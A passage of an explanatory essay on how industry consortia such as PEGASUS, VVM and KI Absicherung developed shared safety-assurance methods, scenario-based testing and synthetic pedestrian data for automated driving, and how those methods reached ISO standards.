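# Precompetitive industry consortia as producers of shared AI assurance methods

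## What precompetitive research and AI assurance are

Companies that compete in the same market sometimes do part of their research together. They form a consortium, a group of organisations with a binding agreement on joint work, including rules on cost, ownership and confidentiality. Their joint research is called precompetitive because its results are inputs to their products, not the products themselves. Over the past decade, makers of cars, trains and aircraft have used consortia to work out how to show that a system containing artificial intelligence is safe enough to use. Developers of the largest AI models have more recently done the same.

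Assurance means producing and judging grounds for confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety. A carmaker that wants to sell a car with automatic emergency braking has to convince its own engineers, and then the authority that approves cars for the road, that the camera software detects pedestrians reliably enough. The industry had long-standing methods for showing this with conventional software, but none that everybody accepted for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. No company could get a method accepted by everybody on its own.

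### Why rivals would share a safety method

The think tank American Compass (2023) describes a precompetitive consortium as a group of competing firms that build a common technology platform, share its intellectual property and then develop rival products on top. *Pre-Competition*, by the law professors Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), found no single accepted definition of "precompetitive" in the American drug industry. Some companies mean a kind of data, such as the sequence of the human genome, while government agencies tend to stress that the results become public. The boundary also keeps moving. One initiative, Arch2POCM, wanted to treat all drug development up to and including mid-stage (Phase II) clinical trials as precompetitive. In their view, the boundary has become a choice made by the industry rather than an objective standard. They add that toolmakers often compete to sell the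 research tools that drug companies regard as common inputs. The same problem arises in assurance, where a carmaker may be willing to share the kind of driving simulator that a simulation company sells.

Safety methods are still good candidates for sharing. A method for testing a pedestrian detector is of little use to its owner unless regulators and customers accept it. If five manufacturers each bring their own, regulators have to understand and trust five methods, and each manufacturer risks investing in one they don't accept. Each company also has a stake in how carefully its rivals test, because the public may turn against automated cars in general when one company's car kills someone.

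Cost is a harder problem, because developing a method takes data, test vehicles and years of specialist work, while a competitor can copy the published result for almost nothing. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit from one company's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. A company that expects large spillovers will spend less than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole, and it has even less reason to spend when its direct rivals benefit. Sharing the cost among members helps, but companies that decline to join can still use the published results.

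Public money is the usual answer. American Compass wants the US Congress to match the funds that an industry's members commit, arguing that subsidizing a shared platform avoids "picking winners and losers". Regulators can also have their own interest in shared research. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration launched the Critical Path Initiative, which was effectively assurance research, though not called that. Its main aim, according to Contreras and Vertinsky, was to get drug companies to pool data and expertise to develop more reliable testing methods.

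However, a company that believes it tests better than its rivals may prefer to keep that advantage, and companies that agree on a common method may choose an undemanding one. Calling research "precompetitive" also does not exempt companies from US competition law.

### What an assurance case contains

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a vocabulary for this field with the electrical standards body IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. Their *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It gives the limits within which the property must lie, the tolerable uncertainty and the conditions under which these apply, nearly all of which are missing from a statement like "the detector is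 safe".

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For automated vehicles the environment takes the form of an operational design domain (ODD): the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. Here is a very small case for a camera-based pedestrian detector, with invented numbers:

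- **Claim:** on city streets, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the detector is safe enough to control the emergency brake.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** it misses at most one in 10,000 pedestrians within the car's braking distance.
    - *Evidence:* results on test images that the developers kept apart from the training images, and a record of how well those images represent the streets, people and weather of the ODD.
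  - **Sub-claim 2:** when the detector's output is unreliable, its confidence score is low and the car relies on radar instead.
    - *Evidence:* a comparison of confidence scores with actual error rates, and trials of the switch to radar on a test track.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an acceptance criterion, the threshold that a measured result must meet before a system counts as safe enough. Somebody has to derive it separately from the test, for instance from how often human drivers hit pedestrians, and then defend it. The criterion also determines how large the test must be. If encounters with pedestrians are independent and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 30,000. A team therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to make the sub-claim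 with 95 per cent confidence.

Developers can easily collect 30,000 images, but it is hard to collect that many independent ones, because neighbouring frames of a video look almost alike and test cars tend to drive the same routes. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, raises this problem and several others. Developers who keep adjusting a network until it does well on the test images have in effect trained it on them, so the score overstates how well the network performs on new images. Ordinary accuracy measures also ignore distance. If a car at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead, it has a full minute to correct the mistake, yet these measures count that miss the same as one directly in front of the bumper. This is why the first sub-claim includes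 the words "within the car's braking distance".

Evidence therefore needs its own support. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview from the supplier Continental of methods for deep neural networks in automated driving, gives a checklist for this. The method that produced the evidence should measure what the claim is about, be known to work, and suit the case at hand. Claims about performance also need a correct metric, representative test data and a statistically significant result. Most of these requirements concern the method rather than any one company's car, so competitors can work on them together.

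Engineers often draw assurance cases in goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy, which is the reasoning from sub-claims to the claim above them, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, such as the ODD, and assumptions that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

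A GSN diagram of the example above would have one rectangle at the top and two below it, indicating that the two lower claims are meant to be enough to establish the upper one. A critical reader can see at once that they aren't enough, because neither covers false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. GSN is mainly useful for making such gaps visible. SCSC stress that setting out an argument in the notation does not prove it.

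### What the older car standards left open

The car industry had a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, long before it had neural networks on the road. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error that freezes the camera image. Engineers rate each hazard by its probability, its severity and how well a driver could control the situation, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be.

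A neural network can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses hazards of this kind. In its terms, the system has a functional insufficiency, or built-in limit, that a triggering event such as snowfall turns into an error. The standard requires developers to understand the system, its limitations and the conditions that expose them.

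For a conventional component, that understanding starts from a written specification. Nobody can write a complete one for "pedestrian", because it would have to state, in pixel values, what every person looks like in every posture, outfit and light. If an engineer could do that, a neural network would be unnecessary. A collection of example images replaces the specification. Whether the component is correct then depends on whether the images are a fair sample of the world, which changes after the car leaves the factory as new vehicles and fashions appear.

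Willers and colleagues list nine weaknesses of this sort, which they call safety concerns, including unreliable confidence scores. A fallback to radar, as in the second sub-claim, only works if the score drops when the network is wrong. But common network designs produce overconfident scores, and some can give arbitrarily high scores to images unlike anything in their training data. Established techniques such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through its possible causes, are hard to apply because no one can tell which features of an image caused the output.

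Rare situations are perhaps the hardest of the nine. Waiting for them to turn up in test drives would take an impossible number of hours. Adding them to the test set by hand means the images are no longer a random sample of what the car will meet, so the measured error rate no longer estimates the error rate on the road. A separate test set for rare cases only partly helps, because a scene that looks difficult to a person may be easy for the network, and one that looks easy may be difficult.

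ISO 21448 identified the right problem, but the method for solving it was missing. In 2020, Willers and colleagues wrote that the industry still had no agreed way to verify and validate machine-learning components in driver assistance or automated driving.

### The parts of a consortium

Contreras and Vertinsky describe an early example of joint research by rivals, the SNP Consortium in genetics, for which Contreras was legal counsel. In 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, set out to map SNPs, the points at which people's DNA differs by a single letter. Their two-year budget was $45 million, of which each drug company reportedly paid $3 million. Every paying member had a seat on the board. The chairman was independent of the members and was the consortium's only employee.

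Academic laboratories did the research, under contracts that barred them from patenting the SNPs they found. The consortium put the data into public databases and gave its members no early access, though members could still patent tests and treatments they developed with the map. The target was 300,000 SNPs, but by 2001 researchers had located 1.4 million, helped by a large and unexpected supply of data from the publicly funded Human Genome Project.

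An assurance consortium also has funders, members, and an agreement on who pays, who owns the results and who may see what. It typically produces data sets, software, catalogues of test methods and worked examples of safety cases. A map of the genome is useful as soon as it is accurate, but a safety method must also be trusted by people outside the consortium. The partners therefore also need a shared test case and a way to get their methods into a standard. The test case lets them try their methods without any company having to open its own product to the others. In the German project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), the test case was detecting pedestrians in single frames from a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

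A presentation from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, classifies consortia by whether participation is open or restricted and whether use of the results is open or restricted. The SNP Consortium limited participation to paying members but released its map to everyone. Restricting the results gives companies a stronger reason to pay, but this is partly self-defeating for a safety method, because a regulator can hardly accept a method it cannot read. The National Academies also advise consortia that create standards to agree on intellectual property early, and warn that a new standard will not become established without a critical mass of participants.

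### From joint work to a standard

People use the word "consortium" for organisations that do quite different things. A research project has a budget, a work plan and an end date. Its partners collect data and run experiments, and someone else has to maintain what they produce once the funding ends. A membership body is funded by dues and can continue indefinitely. It brings companies together, issues guidance and may fund research. A standards committee writes and votes on a document, usually based on others' research.

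At ISO, those votes belong to national standards bodies, not companies. Under the joint ISO/IEC rules (2026), an industrial consortium can become a liaison organisation to a committee if it is not-for-profit and has multinational aims. A project with purely national aims has to work through experts nominated by its country's standards body.

A committee can publish a method in several forms, and they differ a good deal in how much agreement stands behind them.

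| Document | When a committee uses it | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | The market needs something urgently | Simple majority of the participating national bodies that vote | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical specification | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard is out of reach for now | Two-thirds of the participating bodies that vote | No fixed limit; first review within five years |
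| International Standard | The committee has reached consensus | Two-thirds of the participating bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | No fixed limit; first review within five years |

All three can contain requirements. ISO says on its help pages that a PAS reflects broader consensus than a technical specification, but the voting thresholds suggest the opposite.

The route to a full standard is slow. A draft goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote, often followed by a six-week vote on the final text. A project has three years to reach that last stage, with one possible extension of up to a year. A PAS needs only a single eight-week ballot. The committee can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the chair alone can open the ballot. This makes the PAS route attractive to a consortium with a finished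 method and expiring funds. ISO 21448 began as a PAS in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) must not conflict with an existing International Standard, but ISO/IEC allow competing PAS documents on the same subject. Two rival consortia could therefore each have their own method published under the ISO name.

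## PEGASUS and VVM: shared scenario tests for automated driving

PEGASUS, a project of German companies and research institutes, began in January 2016, three years before the first version of ISO 21448 appeared. Its 17 partners set out to agree on how to test a car that drives itself on the motorway. They were five carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen), Bosch, two Continental companies, the testing organisation TÜV SÜD, six smaller engineering and simulation firms, the technical university in Darmstadt, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which coordinated the work. The project ended in June 2019 after a six-month extension.

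The budget was €34.5 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid €16.3 million, or 47 per cent, according to *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, a summary by the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), an associated partner in the project. Three federal ministries, the car industry association VDA and the motoring club ADAC sat on an advisory board, so some of the bodies whose acceptance the method would need could follow its development almost from the start.

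The partners needed a test case that was nobody's product, so they specified an imaginary "highway chauffeur" that follows traffic, changes lanes and makes emergency stops at speeds up to 130 km/h. It is a Level 3 system on the industry's five-level scale, so the driver may do something else but must take over when prompted. *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report to the ministry by Speh, Brade and colleagues, lists some of the corrections Bosch made to the specification. An early version had the car detect a wet road partly from the driver switching on the wipers, but a driver who is doing something else won't switch them on. It also relied on a warning triangle to identify a broken-down car on the hard shoulder, though drivers don't always put one up.

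### Why test drives are not enough

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Steininger, 2019), a talk by a TÜV SÜD engineer, gave the calculation behind the project. On motorways, human drivers cover about 614 million kilometres between fatal accidents. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car halves this risk would take 6.14 billion kilometres of test driving. For comparison, Mercedes drove about 36 million test kilometres before releasing one generation of its E-Class.

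The estimate assumes that fatal accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, so their number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. Over 6.14 billion kilometres, a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average, and four or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. Developers whose test car has four or fewer can therefore be fairly confident that it is safer than a human driver. But a car that is twice as safe would average five, and would have four or fewer only about 44 per cent of the time. Driving 6.14 billion kilometres therefore gives such a car a roughly even chance of showing that it is safer at all, which is a weaker result than showing that it halves the risk.

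If the car has no fatal accidents, a shorter test of about 1.8 billion kilometres would be enough, but a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing it. Any change to the driving software would, in principle, mean starting the test again. Safer roads also require longer tests, because the car is compared with human drivers, who have fewer fatal accidents there. Across all German roads there was one fatal accident per 210 million kilometres in 2012, so the same test there would take about a third of the distance.

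### From a traffic scene to a test

Most motorway driving is uneventful, and a test car learns little from another quiet hour in the right-hand lane. PEGASUS therefore tested situations, or scenarios, instead of distance. It described them at three levels of detail, which Steininger illustrates with a car approaching a traffic jam:

| | Functional scenario | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
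|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Three-lane motorway in a curve | Curve radius 0.6–0.9 km, lanes 2–4 m wide | 0.7 km, 3 m |
| Traffic | Jam moving slowly | Jam speed 0–30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Tested car | Approaching in the middle lane | Speed 80–130 km/h, distance 50–300 m | 100 km/h, 200 m |
| Weather | Summer rain | 0.1–10 mm per hour | 2 mm per hour |

A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss. A logical scenario turns that description into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, and it is the only one of the three that can be run as a test.

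The project sorted the contents of a scene into six layers so that different companies would describe the same scene in the same way. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) lists them in order as the road; traffic infrastructure, such as signs; temporary changes to the first two, such as roadworks; objects, such as cars and animals; weather and light; and digital information, such as an available communication network. The model built on earlier work, but PEGASUS gave it the form that others now use.

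The scenarios went into a shared database run by fka, an engineering company in Aachen. Its data came from test drives, studies of everyday driving, driving simulators and accident records. Bosch, for example, recorded drives with its own test car and uploaded them. Software converted the recordings into a common format, picked out episodes such as lane changes, and assigned each to a logical scenario. Meanwhile, the partners derived requirements from laws, standards and expert knowledge, and turned them into pass criteria. A test case combined a scenario from the database with the criteria that applied to it.

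### Choosing among a million cut-ins

One scenario in the Bosch report is a cut-in. A motorcyclist overtakes the highway chauffeur and swerves aggressively into its lane, while another car follows behind. If the chauffeur brakes too late, it hits the motorcycle, and if it brakes too hard, the car behind may hit it. Speh and colleagues want the chauffeur to brake early and gently, perhaps while moving slightly right within its lane.

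Six parameters roughly describe this scene: the chauffeur's speed and lane position, the curve of the road, and the motorcycle's distance, relative speed and acceleration. Ten values for each give a million concrete tests. At ten minutes each on a test track, including setup, they would take 19 years around the clock. In simulation, at 30 seconds a run, a thousand computers working in real time would finish in about eight hours. But adding two parameters for the car behind raises the count to 100 million, and two more for the weather raise it to ten billion, which would keep the same computers busy for over nine years. Even in simulation, testers therefore have to choose which tests to run.

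The partners proposed choosing test scenarios partly by grouping them. Scenarios in the database are labelled by how critical they are, what they contain and which of the car's functions they involve. Testers use these labels to group scenarios in which they expect the car to behave the same way, then test one from each group and slight variations of it. If the chauffeur passes the chosen cut-in but fails when the motorcycle is two metres closer, the group was poorly defined and the earlier pass is weaker evidence.

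Developers can also use simulation to search for failures. Steininger describes software that changes the parameters automatically, looks for collisions or other violations, and then traces the border of the region in which they occur. In the cut-in, a developer mainly wants to know how close the motorcycle can be, at each relative speed, before the chauffeur can no longer respond safely, so tests far from that border add little. This method should work well for braking, where the outcome changes smoothly with speed and distance. It is less convincing for a camera that fails to detect the motorcycle only when the sun is at a particular angle, because such failures can occur in small, isolated regions that the search misses.

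Testers then run a few selected scenarios on the test track. For cut-ins, PEGASUS used cars that drive a programmed path with a safety driver on board, and a soft guided dummy that the test car can hit without much damage. Last, testers drive on public roads, following instructions about route, weather and time of day. These drives have no direct link to the scenario catalogue, because their purpose is to find unexpected situations. Testers can replay these situations in simulation and add the measurements to the database.

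All of this depends on realistic simulation. In a project poster, Groh, Wagner and colleagues accept that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole. They propose running the same scenario in simulation and on a real road and comparing the results. If the results agree, simulated variations of that scenario may count as evidence. This is a sensible limit on the use of simulation, but it requires a measure of agreement. Speh and colleagues report that no such measure existed for sensor models, and that PEGASUS could not resolve the problem.

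### What a passed test is worth

PEGASUS linked its tests to a safety argument with five layers. The top layer is a model of what would make the public accept automated cars. Below it are safety goals, a logical structure connecting the goals to methods, the methods themselves, and the results. The argument resembles the assurance case described earlier, but its purpose was to show that the PEGASUS method was suitable for proving the safety of an automated car on the motorway. According to Speh and colleagues, some partners mistakenly thought it argued that the car under test was safe. Each company would still have to make that case for its own car.

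The project had also hoped to express a car's safety as a single number. It gave up on this, for reasons that a formula in the Bosch report makes clear. In corrected notation, the probability of an accident is

*P*(accident) = *P*(potentially critical) × *P*(critical | potentially critical) × *P*(accident | critical)

where each term after the first is the chance that a situation gets worse. Scenario tests mainly help to estimate the last term, which is how often the car crashes once it is already in a critical situation. How often it gets into one depends on how it drives. A chauffeur that strictly keeps its distance leaves an inviting gap, so other drivers will probably cut in more often than they do in front of a human. Suppose it crashes in half as many critical cut-ins as a human driver but meets twice as many. Its accident rate from cut-ins is then no better. Recordings of human traffic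 can't supply the missing terms, because they show the situations that human drivers get into.

Without those terms, test results cannot be converted into accidents per kilometre or compared with accident statistics. The partners also could not guarantee that their catalogue was complete. Bosch and others in the working group came to think that the release threshold should not be an acceptable number of accidents. Bosch proposed asking instead, much as a court would, whether the car had caused the danger, for instance by changing lanes without indicating or braking too late for a cut-in. The working group liked parts of the idea but had no time to develop a measure, and left that to later projects.

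Perhaps the most serious weakness is selecting scenarios by how critical they are, which finds situations where human drivers struggle. But an automated car may also fail where no human would, for example by braking for a shadow on an empty road. Speh and colleagues point out that such a scene becomes critical only through the car's own mistake, so no measure of criticality can pick it out beforehand. They warn more generally that if weaknesses in the method go unnoticed, it would systematically approve cars with unacceptable risks.

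Steininger's slides are not quite consistent about what PEGASUS achieved. On one slide, he writes that the test concept ensures, by way of example, that systems drive at least as well as humans. In his conclusions, he writes that no valid statistical proof of this is possible before a car goes on sale, so manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving the car on the road. The second statement fits the Bosch report much better. PEGASUS made testing more systematic but did not provide the acceptance criterion that a safety case needs.

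### City traffic: SET Level and VVM

Two successor projects extended the approach to city traffic, where junctions, cyclists and pedestrians make scenes far more varied. One of them, SET Level, dealt with simulation and ran from March 2019 to October 2022 with 20 partners, according to *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project* (Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022). The partners, who included DLR, linked separate simulation programs into a chain of tools. *Playing It Safe with Simulation*, from the simulation company dSPACE, puts the total budget at more than €30 million, with funding from the economics ministry.

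VVM (Verification and Validation Methods) began in July 2019, just after PEGASUS ended, and continued that project's work on the method with funding from the same ministry. A presentation by Galbas, of Bosch, lists 23 partners, while the project's final press release gives 21. VVM targeted Levels 4 and 5, where the system cannot depend on a human to take over in time.

Spot (2024) explains the reasoning in *VVM*, dSPACE's final report, by analogy with driving lessons. Learners never see every possible junction, so they learn to sort situations into a manageable number of classes, probably fewer than a hundred, and to adjust for influences such as rain or a driver who ignores a red light. The VVM project tried to make this sorting explicit and to work out which combinations of situation and influence are dangerous and why.

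VVM used a procedure called criticality analysis. Experts and accident data suggest a phenomenon that may make traffic dangerous, such as a parked van that hides a cyclist from a turning car. Analysts then propose a causal explanation and check it against recorded traffic and simulations. Galbas (2020) shows this as a loop that continues until the known phenomena explain everything relevant in the data. Testers use the explanation to decide what to vary, here the position of the van and the speed of the cyclist but not the colour of the houses. A causal explanation is a better reason for leaving out tests than similarity alone. However, the decision to stop depends on the data, so the loop can end without finding a danger that nobody has recorded or thought of.

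VVM also tried to make tests reusable along the supply chain. A requirement on the whole car, such as braking in a certain situation, breaks down into requirements on perception, planning and the brakes. If a supplier tests its camera system against the perception requirements, a carmaker should be able to use the result in its own safety argument without repeating the tests. This gives suppliers and carmakers a direct saving from using the same method.

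The project completed its analysis for only one use case, the urban junction. Spot says that it could not identify all the causal relationships relevant to automated driving in cities. It did develop metrics and criteria for releasing Level 4 and 5 cars, but describes these as preparation for standardising release tests. Regulators and standards committees therefore still had to decide how safe is safe enough. Bosch's *German industry proposes new development standard for safe automated driving*, the press release for the closing event in November 2023, made the stronger claim that the results were the world's first structures for verifying the safety of automated vehicles in an urban environment, though it would be fairer to call them a proposal, as its title does.

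### Into formats and standards

The clearest technical results went into OpenX, a family of file formats maintained by the industry association ASAM. OpenDRIVE describes roads, OpenSCENARIO describes what the vehicles on them do, and the Open Simulation Interface (OSI) connects sensor models to a simulator. A scenario in the shared database is of little use if each company's simulator reads it differently, which was a problem at the time.

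ASAM (2021) describes how PEGASUS partners wrote simple scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, imported them into the simulator CarMaker and compared interpretations. OpenDRIVE had long been in use but had split into many dialects. OpenSCENARIO was newer and harder to interpret consistently. The project thus tested formats that it had not created. There is evidence of more direct work on OSI, since Bosch built radar and camera models for the interface and its report discusses the changes to OSI version 3 that affected those models.

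The six-layer model has spread furthest. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted structured model of an ODD for scenario-based testing, and says that OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE implement parts of it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) draws on PEGASUS in a framework for farm machinery. These uses are good evidence of influence because adoption was voluntary. They show that engineers find the vocabulary useful. It is harder to establish whether the tests make cars safer.

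Claims that PEGASUS influenced formal standards need more care. Steininger's talk was subtitled "PEGASUS delivers the standards for highly automated driving", but its last slides list the transfer of results into standards as future work. Speh and colleagues say that ISO 21448 adopted the project's way of specifying scenarios. This is plausible, because Bosch had people in both the project and the working group that wrote the standard, and they could have brought the idea into it. But the same overlap makes this the claim of an interested party, since a company involved in both is likely to recognise its own ideas in the result.

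ISO has since published a series of standards on test scenarios for automated driving. ISO 34501 covers vocabulary, 34502 a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, 34503 the description of an operational design domain, 34504 the categorisation of scenarios, and 34505 their evaluation and the generation of test cases. PEGASUS was in touch with the responsible working group by 2019, and the series shares PEGASUS's basic approach. The similarity is weak evidence of who influenced whom, since several countries were working on the same problem.

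Japan has the strongest claim to ISO 34502, published in 2022. Its economy ministry, METI, funded SAKURA, a research project that collected traffic data and developed scenarios from them. The carmakers' association JAMA published a safety evaluation framework built on the same approach, and Japanese experts led the drafting of the ISO document. As in Germany, the government paid for shared research while rival manufacturers worked out a common method. The Japanese groups also answered the question PEGASUS left open more definitely, proposing that an automated car should avoid every accident that is reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful human driver would have prevented. For a cut-in, this means using traffic data to decide which gaps and speeds are foreseeable, and a model of a careful driver to decide which of the resulting collisions were avoidable. Speh and colleagues had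 suggested that a reference level for each scenario might settle the question, but they had no agreed reference to offer.

Researchers in the two programmes knew each other's work. Steininger lists METI, JAMA, Toyota, Honda and Nissan among the project's contacts, and Form presented PEGASUS in 2018 at a workshop of SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving. Mosebach (2022) presented VVM's flow of data from functional to concrete scenarios at another SIP-adus workshop. Ideas probably moved in both directions through these exchanges, but they don't show that any particular clause of ISO 34502 came from Germany.

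## KI Absicherung: partners, money, data and successors

PEGASUS and VVM tested how a whole car behaves in traffic and left the neural networks inside it as a separate problem. In July 2019, the month VVM began, 24 companies and research institutes took up that problem in KI Absicherung. They tried to develop methods for showing whether a network performs its task safely, using pedestrian detection at urban junctions as their test case. The organisers meant KI Absicherung and VVM to complement each other. According to the supplier Valeo's final report, *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), VVM was to define safety goals for the complete vehicle, while KI Absicherung worked out how to provide evidence for a single component.

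### Partners and money

The project ran for three years, until June 2022, on a budget of €41 million. The federal economics ministry contributed €19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. That is 47 per cent, the same share as in PEGASUS. The partners were four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers (including Bosch, Continental and Valeo), seven technology companies (including Intel and the computer-graphics firm Mackevision) and eight universities and research institutes. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and coordinated the science. Nagel gives the number of partners as 28, probably including four external companies that Bär counts separately in *KI Absicherung*, a participant's account of the project.

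KI Absicherung was the first of four AI projects in a flagship initiative on autonomous and connected driving that the industry association VDA had set up. The ministry and the industry steered the four projects jointly, so that each could use the others' results. One of the government's aims for the projects was to secure the German car industry's lead in automated driving. Foreign companies such as Intel took part through German subsidiaries.

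Valeo joined for practical reasons. Nagel writes that no company could have produced shared data on this scale alone, and that public projects let a supplier work with the carmakers that buy its products. Valeo planned to start using the results in 2025 in five product lines, including a parking assistant and a lidar sensor. It put in more working hours than planned and paid for the hours its grant didn't cover.

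Fraunhofer IAIS, the project's scientific coordinator, describes the outcome as an industry consensus on how to build a safety argument from evidence, but the consensus covered only part of the industry. Mercedes-Benz, whose parent Daimler had been a PEGASUS partner, was not a member, and neither was any carmaker based outside Germany. The partners included no approval authority or vehicle inspection body. TÜV Rheinland's consulting arm only administered the grant for the ministry.

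### How the partners divided the work

The consortium split the work into five subprojects. One built pedestrian detectors, all deep neural networks, for the others to test. Another generated artificial images for training and testing. A third collected and developed methods for measuring and reducing the networks' weaknesses, and a fourth combined the evidence in an assurance case. The last handled management, publicity and contact with standards committees.

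The project had six milestones. The partners were to have a first set of detectors and a first description of the junction after six months, the image-generating software after nine, first versions of all the methods after 18, and a first safety argument after 24. They had to complete the methods and a machine-readable description of the possible scenes after 32 months. The sixth milestone was the end of the project.

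The 36-month schedule was tight because the subprojects depended on each other. The methods group needed trained networks, the networks had to be trained on images, and the image producers needed to know which scenes the safety argument would require. Nearly everything had to run in parallel, so some groups started with public data sets and switched to the project's own images when these became good enough.

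The partners used joint subcontracts to hire outside companies for services they all needed. BIT Technology Solutions helped define the interfaces between the image-generating tools. Neurocat, an AI testing company, supplied methods for finding gaps in test data, and evidence on how well individual safety measures worked. Joint subcontracts also partly address the toolmaker problem that Contreras and Vertinsky described, because the consortium could pay a toolmaker for its work instead of expecting it to give its product away.

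The partners also needed to run each other's networks, so they used a common Docker container (a packaged software environment that works the same way on every computer) and agreed on code templates and label formats. They planned to release the detectors every six months. Before each release, an automatic pipeline tested whether the code was complete, its licences were acceptable, and the network could be trained and run.

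Nagel reports that many of the pipeline's tests in the third release failed even though other partners were using the same code without problems. The partners then simplified the procedure. Developers ran their networks themselves and uploaded the predictions for the test images, and the pipeline only compared these with the correct answers. It did this for only two networks because nobody asked for more.

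### What the consortium set out to produce

Nagel lists 147 planned results, not counting management and publicity:

| Group | Results | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and catalogues | 40 | Specifications, definitions, overviews, templates |
| Reviews, evaluations and guidelines | 33 | Surveys of existing research, assessments, instructions |
| Methods and measures | 18 | Ways to analyse a network's safety or improve it |
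| Tools | 16 | Software and computing infrastructure |
| Models | 15 | Neural networks and the code to run them |
| Methodology | 13 | General procedures, concepts and descriptive models |
| Synthetic data | 12 | Images, lidar data, recorded human movement |

Half of the €41 million project's results were in the first two groups, which consisted mainly of documents. These documents served one of the project's main aims, agreement among the partners. Two companies can't compare their detectors until they agree on what counts as a pedestrian, how far away one must be detected and how to score a partial match.

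### Artificial pedestrians

Nagel gives several reasons why the partners did not rely on recordings from real streets. People have to label most real images by hand, European privacy law restricts filming in public, and nobody can safely record a child running in front of a car. The partners looked at 14 existing data sets, some real and some synthetic, and none met all their requirements. Synthetic images come with exact labels because the software already has the position of every pedestrian it draws. Competitors can also share them more easily because they raise few questions about usage rights.

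However, the simulators of the time were not good enough for KI Absicherung, which needed raw camera and lidar data of the highest quality to train and test its networks. Simulators based on video games produced attractive images, but often by covering simple shapes with detailed textures. Simulated laser beams hit only the simple shapes, so the lidar data would have been far too inaccurate.

The partners first described what a scene could contain. Valeo supplied a map of a junction in the OpenDRIVE format, and the fourth subproject built an ontology, a structured vocabulary of road users, objects, weather and light, and how each can vary. Project members who needed particular images sent requests to the team responsible for corner cases, which are situations where a network fails although it could be expected to succeed. DLR's final report, *KI Absicherung* (Gimm and Schicktanz, 2022), calls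 this team the "gate-keeper". The team combined and ranked the requests, then passed them on for production.

DLR also contributed situations from real traffic. Its researchers searched recorded movements of road users for critical encounters, and the most critical scene was then recreated artificially. Such recordings are a useful check on the ontology, because people listing everything that might happen at a junction will probably miss some real situations.

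BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision produced most of the images and delivered them in numbered batches. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting data set, which uses both real-time rendering and rendering that models the physics of light. The images come with outlines of people and objects, two- and three-dimensional boxes around pedestrians and, for some images, body posture and matching lidar data. Extensive metadata describe the pedestrians and their surroundings, so a tester can measure how the miss rate changes with a particular property of the scene. *SynPeDS* lists authors from BMW, Bosch, Opel, ZF and Intel, among others, so direct competitors had agreed on a detailed way to describe a pedestrian.

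Lidar was harder to simulate than a camera. Valeo wrote a model of a laser scanner that plugged into Intel's rendering software. A real scanner measures different parts of a scene at slightly different times, which can shift a measured point onto the wrong object. Labelling such a point by where it landed would have given it the wrong label, so the partners generated a second, ideal set of points without these sensor effects.

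### What was wrong with the data

The partners agreed on a common label format in November 2019. By mid-2021 the two producers had not fully implemented it, and their batches could not be completely combined. In one Mackevision batch, the labels gave a pedestrian's position in space, but a faulty matrix made it impossible to calculate the pedestrian's position in the image. One of BIT's early batches had errors that nobody could repair. The partners wrote correction scripts, which every user first had to run separately.

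Faulty labels are a serious problem for a project about evidence, because a network trained on them learns the wrong positions, and a correct detection tested against them can look like an error. Valeo's team reported misplaced and wrongly rotated boxes while trying to train a detector that combined camera and lidar. Enough labelled data for three-dimensional detection arrived only in the first half of 2021, although the milestone for the image-generating software had been due in March 2020. Nagel nevertheless reports that all six milestones were met in full. Both can be true, since software can run before its output is usable for every purpose.

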